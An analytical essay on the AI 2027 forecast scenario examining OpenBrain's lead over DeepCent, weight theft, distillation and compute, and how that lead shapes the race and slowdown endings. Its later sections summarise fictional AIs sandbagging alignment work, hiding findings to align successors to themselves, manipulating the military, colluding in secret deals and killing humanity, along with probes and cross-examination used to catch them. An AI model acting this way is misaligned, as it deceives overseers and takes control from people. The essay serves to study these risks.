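# OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent and other rivals in the AI 2027 scenario

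## How far ahead is OpenBrain at the start, and where does the figure come from?

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows artificial intelligence from mid-2025 through 2027, when AI systems take over AI research, and then splits into two endings, in one of which nearly all humans are killed. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, joined full time by Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

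*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race in which OpenBrain, a fictional US company, has the best AI systems in the world. Its US competitors and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, are some months behind. The scenario uses invented names to avoid singling out a real company, and DeepCent stands in for a group that includes DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The size of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent matters a great deal to the plot because it determines whether OpenBrain's leaders think they have time to stop and examine a system that may be working against them.

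The AI Futures Project based *AI 2027* on trend extrapolation, expert feedback and wargames, according to the web edition. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. The group wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and wrote that. When it reached an ending, it scrapped the draft and began again. The exercises are of limited help in explaining the opening lead. In the version the project describes on its website, the players start with a gap already chosen for them, in April 2027, when a US company has just automated coding and China has already stolen its AI.

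When the scenario was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can). Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of AGI, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case and said the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. The same reluctance to make changes explains much of OpenBrain's lead.

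### What "months ahead" means

The scenario's opening figures are leads, measured in calendar months. A lead is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the follower, at its own speed, needs to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both companies move at the same speed. A follower moving at half the leader's speed needs a year to cover a six-month lead, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

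A company's speed depends partly on how much AI helps with its research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures this help with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so its algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without. The definition compares two versions of the same project, one with recent AI helping the researchers and one without, both with almost no growth in computing power. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It excludes progress from using more compute (the processing power for training AI models, running them and doing experiments), which the forecast treats as about half of all AI progress. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore raises the overall pace by about a quarter.

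### The 3 to 9 months

The scenario introduces OpenBrain's competitors in late 2025, as OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacentres, with one parenthetical sentence: "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain." The sentence has no footnote, and "imagine" is accurate, because the two supplements most likely to contain a derivation have none. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland model the speed of one leading project and take its leadership as given. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumes for his projection that OpenAI will be the leading company in 2027, but remarks in a note that his "leading AI company" could be read as the top one to three companies. His forecast therefore can't establish the size of the lead, since it would fit three equally advanced companies just as well.

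The closest thing to an explanation came sixteen months after publication, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Asked why the scenario had one company clearly ahead, Lifland recalled that OpenAI was probably ahead when the team started in early 2024, and that their default was to predict things would stay much the same. The race seemed to be getting closer as publication approached, but such a large change would have affected the whole story, so they left the lead alone. Lifland attributed OpenAI's early lead mostly to a head start in using much more compute than anyone else. He thought the team could perhaps have foreseen a closer race if they had guessed that compute would not stay so concentrated.

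So the 3 to 9 months is roughly the lead as it stood in early 2024, carried forward to late 2025 and then into 2027. That is a reasonable way to begin a scenario, but the figure has much less support than the scenario's modelled quantities. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the real lead among top US companies at 0 to 2 months. Lifland told AXRP that having several evenly matched companies would change a lot: racing between them could be worse, power would probably be less concentrated, and the public would see new systems sooner.

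### DeepCent's six months

AI 2027 gives more support for its Chinese figure. It puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026, with a footnote comparing two real systems trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it was competitive with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. The releases were one month apart, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and so presumably had something about as good as R1 a few months before o1's release.

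The dates are correct. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about six and a half weeks later, on 20 January 2025. The direction of the correction is also plausible, and the footnote leaves out public evidence for it. OpenAI had released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, a little over four months before R1. That interval does not measure the lead directly, because o1-preview was weaker than the finished o1, but the early release shows that OpenAI had the basic method working well before December.

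What the footnote lacks is the same allowance for DeepSeek. A lead compares the dates on which two companies *had* a capability, so the sum is:

lead = gap between releases + (time OpenAI held its model before release − time DeepSeek held its own)

Release dates understate the lead only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. That may well be so, since a company trying to catch up has every reason to publish fast. But DeepSeek also finished R1 before releasing it, and had shown a preview on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's. For a gap of six and a half weeks between releases to reflect a six-month lead, OpenAI must have held a model of R1's quality about four and a half months longer than DeepSeek did. The footnote doesn't establish that number, so its argument supports a lead of "more than a month", but the six-month figure is a judgement.

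The second step extends the estimate from early 2025 to mid-2026. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, has China staying about six months behind the internal US frontier until early 2027, when it steals OpenBrain's Agent-2. The scenario therefore relies on one comparison between two models for a gap that lasts about two years. Its reasons for expecting the gap to persist mostly concern compute. Six months is also the middle of the range for "the others", so at the start of the story DeepCent is no further behind than a typical US rival.

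### Public leads and internal leads

The R1 footnote depends on the difference between a company's public models and its internal ones, which matters throughout the scenario. In late 2025, OpenBrain has finished training Agent-1, but its latest public model is still Agent-0. Early in 2026, several competitors release models that match or beat Agent-0, including one with open weights. A customer comparing products would then conclude that OpenBrain had lost its lead. OpenBrain regains the public lead when it releases Agent-1.

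By 2027 the difference is much larger. In January, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because of its dangers and partly because the company would rather use it for research. In July the trailing US companies release systems that approach "OpenBrain's automated coder from January". That six-month gap is well within the original range, but it compares the rivals' public products with OpenBrain's private ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that a release often trails the internal result by a few months. If that holds for the rivals too, they had these systems in perhaps April or May, and the lead between internal models is closer to three or four months. But these systems don't quite match OpenBrain's January coder, so the lead would be longer than that.

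Going by public products alone, the rivals are briefly ahead in July. OpenBrain has used Agent-3, a superhuman coder, internally since March, but the last release the story describes before then is a cheap version of Agent-1 from late 2026. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is far better than anything the rivals have.

OpenBrain can keep its best model secret because no competitor is about to sell a better one. Lifland agreed on AXRP that a closer race would probably shrink the gap between internal and public models. In its *Summary* of the scenario, the AI Futures Project says the public is already months behind internal capabilities, and it expects that delay to hide far more progress once AI is doing the research.

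### Why compute is supposed to keep OpenBrain in front

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues put this at the equivalent of 3 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024), twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, 450,000 come from smuggled chips, 800,000 from Huawei's domestic chips and 250,000 from legal imports. The collective that DeepCent leads uses almost half of China's compute, or about 6% of the world's total. Dean puts the leading US company's share at an average of 14% over roughly the same period.

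By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, China 10%, and all US companies together 70%. Pooling has given DeepCent nearly all of China's share, but OpenBrain still has twice China's total. The Chinese chips are also older and of mixed types, which makes them harder to run as one system.

Compute matters for training larger models, but AI 2027 puts more weight on its use in experiments. Once AI systems do most of the research work, ideas and code are plentiful, and progress is limited by the chips needed to test them. In Dean's projection, the leading company spends 4% of its compute on research experiments in 2024 and 35% by the end of 2027, while running the AI researchers takes only about 6%. A follower with good AI but few chips has many AI researchers waiting to run experiments. This is why DeepCent, even with the stolen Agent-2, works at only half of OpenBrain's pace.

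Dean also expects a lead to compound, because the company with the best AI can spend its higher earnings on more compute and use the AI to speed up its own research.

This argument explains fairly convincingly why DeepCent does not catch up, and the compute shares are the best supported of the scenario's opening figures. Dean builds them up from chip production and company spending, and labels them "uncertain but informed". But the argument doesn't show why a two-to-one advantage in chips would produce a lead of six months rather than three or twelve. It also explains the lead over US rivals much less well. In Dean's illustration for the end of 2027, OpenAI has 20% of the world's compute and Google's AGI effort has 16%. Because that difference is small, OpenBrain's lead over Google has to come mostly from the compounding of a lead it already had.

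Compute is also the hardest part of a lead to take, since DeepCent can smuggle only limited numbers of chips and has constant supply trouble. The other two parts, model weights and algorithmic secrets, can be copied. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. OpenBrain's weights take up several terabytes on a guarded server, so stealing them is a major operation. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, and they are much smaller. In *Security Forecast*, Dean treats the most important secrets of a given month as about ten kilobytes of text. He estimates that around a thousand employees at a leading US company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

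## How do stolen weights and automated research change the lead?

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Chinese intelligence agencies are already stealing OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets a little at a time by mid-2026, and they also want the model weights. China's hackers think they can steal the weights with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can either steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too strong to get past.

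China waits to steal OpenBrain's weights, which seems right given the scenario's numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a stolen Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. By Dean's figures, DeepCent's own models provide the same speedup by December 2026 anyway, so an early theft would give it about half a year of slightly faster research. Waiting lets China target Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January 2027 and is still improving.

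China has to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for Agent-2 only if it has one chance to steal weights. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, says thieves might get only one chance but wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. With many chances, China would do better to steal Agent-1 first and Agent-2 later.

### The theft of Agent-2

OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government in February 2027. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. It is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work in parallel. The White House adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, but they come too late. China's leaders order the theft of Agent-2's weights, and early one morning a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, which is clearly a state operation. The President orders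 retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage.

DeepCent can now use Agent-2 straight away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report for the US research institute RAND, points out that a thief with the weights can run and adapt a model without doing any research of its own. DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its mixture of chips, and it uses Agent-2 to help with that work.

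Dean's figures give a rough idea of how much the theft helps DeepCent. By April 2027 DeepCent has a progress multiplier of 4. If it were still six months behind, its multiplier would be about the same as OpenBrain's in October 2026, which was less than 2. But the stolen copy starts going out of date immediately, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day and has Agent-3 by March.

Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen superhuman AI researcher would erase America's advantage. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 doesn't erase it, mainly because DeepCent has only half of OpenBrain's compute. Agent-2 is also weaker than the system Harjas has in mind.

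### How likely is a theft like this?

RAND grades security from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which stops top-priority operations by the most capable states. Dean considers a company's weights secure at a given level if the company has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing them within two months. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China steals its weights, so it can stop criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders with budgets of up to $1 million. Stopping routine operations by state agencies, with perhaps 100 people and $10 million, requires level 4.

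Dean's forecast of level 3 for December 2026 has held up well. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. If they are right, Dean's forecast was slightly too high.

As evidence for the theft, Dean cites a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 participants, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier model weights from a US company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The poll is decent support for a theft at some point, but not for one in February 2027, since the question allowed almost three more years. People at such workshops are also probably more worried about theft than most.

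The polls fit less well with OpenBrain's recovery afterwards. In January 2025, ten participants in another session gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out about a theft within a month. They gave a 42% chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant datacentre project, would reach level 5 before 2028. Dean raised both estimates because he thought fast AI progress would bring the government in sooner. That is plausible, but both changes make a second theft harder.

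Dean also allows about twelve months to get from level 3 to level 5. Most of the Berkeley participants rejected the idea that a government could do this in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion, which is consistent with Dean's estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less optimistic about protecting algorithmic secrets, and warn that the isolated, hardened buildings needed for the top level can take years to complete.

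### Why the lead gets shorter while the gap gets wider

Dean lists progress multipliers for both companies. The last column divides OpenBrain's by DeepCent's.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 (race ending) | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

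The ratio falls only once, after the theft, and the drop is small because OpenBrain's own multiplier more than doubles over the same four months. The ratio then doubles by August and again by December. Dean doesn't derive DeepCent's figures, so they are best read as a judgement of what a stolen model and half the chips would be worth.

AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027, down from six months in mid-2026. Although the lead is shorter, it represents more research progress than the six-month lead did.

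As an illustration, take one month of unaided progress to mean the algorithmic progress that a company would make in a month without AI help. In mid-2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5, so its lead is worth:

6 months × 1.5 = 9 months of unaided progress

The sum for August 2027 needs a multiplier for June. If DeepCent is two months behind and its multiplier is 10, then OpenBrain's was probably about 10 in June, which fits between Dean's 5 for April and 25 for August. The average from June to August is then 17.5:

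2 months × 17.5 = 35 months of unaided progress

At its August speed of 10x, DeepCent would need 3.5 months to close a gap of 35 months of research at normal speed. In mid-2026, at roughly 1.3x, it would have needed about seven months to close a gap of nine. OpenBrain's lead in calendar time therefore falls by two-thirds and DeepCent's catch-up time by half, even though the research gap almost quadruples.

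By the same arithmetic, a two-month lead is consistent with the theft and the multipliers in the story. Suppose that DeepCent drew level with OpenBrain in February and then progressed half as fast, which is the pace AI 2027 gives it. With multipliers of about 3 in February and 4 in March, followed by the figures above, OpenBrain makes 58 months of unaided progress by August and DeepCent makes 29. OpenBrain passed 29 in the middle of June, so DeepCent would be a month and a half behind. The time DeepCent spent getting Agent-2 to run properly could account for the other two weeks.

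These sums leave out compute growth and diminishing returns. Later improvements may be harder to find or may add less, so 35 months of research need not produce a gap in ability four times as large as nine months did. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect OpenBrain to run up against the limits of Agent-4's design soon after September. DeepCent also doesn't have to rediscover everything, because it learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before China loses its last spy. That knowledge should bring DeepCent's catch-up time below 3.5 months.

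### Would China steal only once?

After the theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By May the company has restricted its datacentres' outside connections so much that copying Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, in a similar theft would take more than three months. China could attempt a more ambitious operation, but US intelligence agencies are confident they would detect it in advance. By August DeepCent has to train its own models.

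One commenter who read the scenario before its release thinks China would probably have stolen from Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, though a single theft remains possible. The commenter has become less confident in limits on outgoing data because developers seem to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Thieves might also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. This could transfer much of a model's value without the full file if most of that value comes from reinforcement learning, but it would transfer less if most comes from the enormous underlying model, as AI 2027 seems to assume.

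AI 2027 describes a second theft as very plausible and the choice to include only one as close to a toss-up. It includes only one partly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another slower and more difficult, and partly because China was only two or three months behind and so had little to gain.

The argument about delay is the better one. Two or three months matter in 2027, when two months of OpenBrain's work equals 35 months of unaided progress. But a theft only helps DeepCent if it takes less time than OpenBrain's lead. If copying the file takes more than three months and DeepCent is two months behind, the stolen model will be older than DeepCent's own by the time it arrives.

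That makes the size of the file very important, and Dean expects it to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 in December. Under May's restrictions, a file half the size would take a little over six weeks to steal, which is less than DeepCent's two-month lag. Dean avoids this result by assuming that OpenBrain's security improves as its models get smaller. That might happen, but OpenBrain's protection would then depend on a year of rapid security work, and the people Dean polled were less optimistic about that than he was. A second theft, as the commenter guessed, seems at least as likely as the version in the story.

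### Distillation without a break-in

A competitor can distil a model that is on sale by asking it many questions. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company was accusing seven China-based labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports 151 million training queries for Alibaba alone.

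Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to complain about them. The US government, which isn't neutral either, has reached similar conclusions. In a 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and describe distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe it makes development significantly faster, but they don't estimate how many months it saves.

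Some of the advisory's details are imprecise. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. The most useful example is more recent. The agencies report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and the advisory came out in September, so Moonshot was learning from one of the best public models within about three months of its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable.

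Blocking accounts may not be enough. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks companies may be able to stop direct distillation campaigns fairly easily but would find it much harder to stop a developer from buying other people's conversations with a model.

Outsiders can only distil a model they can use, so OpenBrain's secrecy about Agent-2 and Agent-3 also protects them from distillation until it releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027. Agent-3-mini is a distilled version of Agent-3 and is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Judging by the real cases, Chinese developers would start collecting its answers immediately. AI 2027 does not include this in DeepCent's progress that summer. Distillation probably wouldn't bring DeepCent level with Agent-4, but it is a way to catch up that the scenario largely leaves out.

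### Secrets that fit in a conversation

OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than its weights. Dean rates the security of the secrets below level 3 in December 2026, when around 2,000 employees have broad access to them and about 20 of those employees are passing information to China. He starts from a spy rate of about 0.5%, roughly the rate among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. In his forecast for August 2027, only 200 people have access and one is a spy, whom the government catches by wiretapping staff. The ten participants in his second poll thought it about as likely as not that a US government project would have at least one spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers, even after screening.

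Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that secrets are harder to guard, because they are in people's heads, documents and messages as well as on servers. The 20 experts they consulted thought that even unsophisticated attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses. Attackers can also break in through computer systems. Harjas describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts.

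By August 2027, even a small leak from OpenBrain could help a rival a lot. The RAND report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, eight months of progress makes up for having half as much training compute. With a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain would make that much progress in about ten days.

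But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a company needs enough compute, data and engineering talent to use a stolen training recipe, and DeepCent would still have only half as many chips as OpenBrain for testing and improving whatever it learned. The US rivals are in a better position because together they have more compute than OpenBrain, and in May 2027 some of their employees still share houses with OpenBrain's. Leaked secrets may therefore threaten OpenBrain's lead over its US rivals more than its lead over China.

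## How does a lead of two months produce the race and slowdown endings?

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals other than the ones they tried to give it. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But the probes can give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm so far has been false.

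The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government puts OpenBrain under an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Opponents of a pause tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They think a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

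AI 2027 includes two versions of the committee's vote. In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The evidence and the lead are the same in both, so the endings differ because two members vote differently. The two-month lead is the best argument for racing, but it doesn't decide the vote. Public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment produce the slowdown vote.

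The opponents of a pause also leave out a plan the White House drew up in August to hand the trailing US companies' datacentres to OpenBrain if America's lead came under threat. They mention only sabotage and a treaty as ways to protect the lead. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, and it rescues OpenBrain in the slowdown ending. If the committee had considered it, the case for racing would have been much weaker.

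### What OpenBrain does with a bigger lead

After the vote to keep racing, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is still misaligned and is now more careful. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November.

By then DeepCent is three months behind. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 25 in August to 50 in September, and Agent-4 reaches about 70 in October. Leaving out diminishing returns, as before, the three-month lead is worth:

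25 + 50 + 70 = 145 months of unaided progress

That is about twelve years of research at normal speed, compared with 35 months in August.

China is now desperate for both sides to slow down, because its leader understands that America's AI could soon bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, and most of the American public supports negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues.

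In October a lead of two months was too short to risk a pause. By November it has grown to three months, and OpenBrain's leaders refuse to pause because they see the lead as a chance to win. This refusal is harder to defend, because a pause on both sides would have preserved the lead, while a pause by OpenBrain alone would have used it up. The leaders could reasonably have worried that China would cheat, but they don't give that as their reason.

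Agent-5 offers the committee untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race, and the committee gives it more autonomy. This part of the scenario is believable. Kokotajlo and colleagues think December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries hand over more of their armed forces to their AIs and quickly build robot factories. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, though people believe it will serve America and China. OpenBrain keeps its lead over DeepCent throughout, but in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological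 weapons.

### How OpenBrain spends its lead and gets it back

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first investigates Agent-4. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They isolate older versions of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions about its research. The versions can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another. The team discovers that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inside of a neural network, and has hidden this so that it can align the next AI to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

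The investigation takes only a few weeks, so the committee could have chosen something neither side proposed, which was to investigate for a month and then vote again with most of the lead intact. A real committee couldn't count on such a quick answer, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a company would never catch an AI like Agent-4 scheming.

Replacing Agent-4 slows OpenBrain more than investigating it would. OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on the older Agent-2 and makes it reason in plain English, so that people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without someone noticing. By reading its reasoning, researchers learn which training methods instil the goals they want, and in January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. Safer-2 is roughly as capable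 as Agent-4 was in October.

OpenBrain has therefore taken about three months to get back to where it started, longer than its two-month lead. If DeepCent had stayed two months behind OpenBrain's original path, it would have reached Agent-4's October level in December, a month before Safer-2 did. This is consistent with the scenario, which has the two sides roughly even in December.

OpenBrain has now used up its lead, and it needs more compute to move faster than DeepCent and get ahead again. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of the five largest trailing US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain 50% of the world's compute, five times as much as DeepCent. Brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as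 DeepSeek's did with its V3 model, but AIs now do all the research in both countries.

OpenBrain can also use compute for safety work while research continues. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that it might use 40% of its compute budget for alignment training instead of 1%. If that means 40% of all its compute, OpenBrain would still have 30% of the world's total for everything else, three times DeepCent's total share. With OpenBrain's original 20% share, the same policy would have left it with 12%, barely more than DeepCent.

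Sabotage also helps OpenBrain. By December, US cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent, such as repeatedly checking its data for tampering, slow DeepCent's progress by about 25%, rising to 40% by February. China's attacks slow OpenBrain too, but by less.

In February 2028 OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent-1 has one of 150. At those speeds OpenBrain's lead grows each month by:

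200 − 150 = 50 months of unaided progress

The scenario leaves open whether DeepCent's pace of 150 already includes the sabotage. If it doesn't, DeepCent's real pace is 90 and the lead grows by 110 months' worth of research every month. Either way, OpenBrain would need at most a few weeks to rebuild the 35-month gap it had in August.

The merger only works if the rival companies cooperate. Their leaders accept token payments and don't sue, in exchange for a place in the combined project. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that forcing them would be extremely difficult, both politically and legally. OpenBrain also can't repeat the merger, since it has already absorbed its main US rivals. And the merger leaves the most powerful AI in the world under the control of a committee of perhaps 10 to 20 executives and officials, some of whom fantasise about ruling the world.

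### The terms of the final deal

OpenBrain doesn't stay cautious for long. In December, China again wants both sides to slow down, and is considering war if they don't. The two governments discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but do nothing, because neither wants to be seen giving in. In February, Safer-3 gives the President three options: keep America's AI contained, race, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April, some alignment researchers beg for more time before OpenBrain hands the work over to Safer-4. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is too close behind, even though OpenBrain has far more compute.

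DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4, but it would fall further behind if it stopped to rebuild. It picks a quick alignment method that is supposed to have little effect on performance. The method fails, so OpenBrain's slowdown has made only one of the two leading AIs safe.

In July 2028 the misaligned DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth and will help overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. The AIs also write a public peace treaty, under which both countries replace their chips with new ones. The new chips can run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces both the treaty and the secret deal.

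Both endings therefore finish with a bargain between two AIs, and in the slowdown ending the stronger AI gets the larger share. But more American power helps people only if America's AI is aligned. In the race ending, a longer lead might have won Agent-5 better terms from DeepCent's AI, but humans would still have died. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 bargains for its American overseers, so the compute merger gets them a better deal.

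The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power in its introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo and colleagues are less certain about the second outcome, and think the committee might either give up its power or keep it permanently.

### Would a longer lead, or none, change the choice?

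With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have spent three months replacing Agent-4 and stayed ahead without taking anyone else's datacentres. The main argument for racing in October would have failed, and only two members had to switch to change the outcome of the vote. A longer lead would probably have helped then. It would have made less difference in November, when OpenBrain's leaders refused a pause because they were winning.

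In the scenario, the two sides are level in December 2027 and still don't reach an agreement. OpenBrain has five times the compute by then and can expect to pull ahead. Expected leads seem to matter more than current ones. China, which expects to lose, seeks an agreement in August and again in the autumn or winter of both endings, and each time the US turns it down or lets the matter drop. If so, a treaty is most likely when neither side can tell who would win, which a fivefold advantage in compute makes unlikely.

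A longer lead also helps little if alignment takes much longer than three months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far shorter than that. If so, OpenBrain is extraordinarily lucky to have an aligned model by January.

Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept this. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. They prefer slowing down to racing, but say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and isn't a recommendation.

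The AI Futures Project published its recommendation, *AI 2040* (also called Plan A), in July 2026. In that scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a discussion thread also titled *AI 2040*, Tremlett (2026) lists the scenario's authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Four of the six also wrote AI 2027.

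Plan A would have companies in several countries develop AI slowly under a verified agreement, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Sharing algorithmic secrets would presumably shrink the leader's advantage. In the slowdown ending, the US instead makes slowing down feasible by giving one company an enormous advantage.

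Semafor's *Reed's view* reports that AI accelerationists dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. AI 2027 doesn't require that outcome to be inevitable, but its race ending does depend on Agent-4 being misaligned. If Agent-4 were aligned, the six who voted to continue would have been right to keep the lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that most of the people they have spoken to at leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown. Another objection is that governments won't agree to one. In the Axios interview, Kokotajlo answers that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

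### The same argument in 2026

The argument for racing that prevails in October 2027 in the scenario's race ending already has supporters in the US government. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that America can't pause because China won't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replies in effect that racing at all costs seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

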